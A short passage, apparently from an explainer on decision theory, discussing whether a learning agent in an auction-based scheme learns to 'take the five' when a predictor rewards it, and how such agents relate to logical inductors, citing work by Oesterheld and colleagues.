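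If a predictor rewards the agent for taking the five and can foresee every choice, including the tests, the agent also learns to take the five. But if the predictor can't foresee the tests, it pays nothing extra during them, and the agent could reject the better habit for the same reason the exploring agent did.

The auction's two conditions also don't require the agent's estimates for related options to be consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices for related sentences are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could require this. They conjecture that one could build an agent that meets their two conditions from a logical inductor that explores pseudo-randomly.
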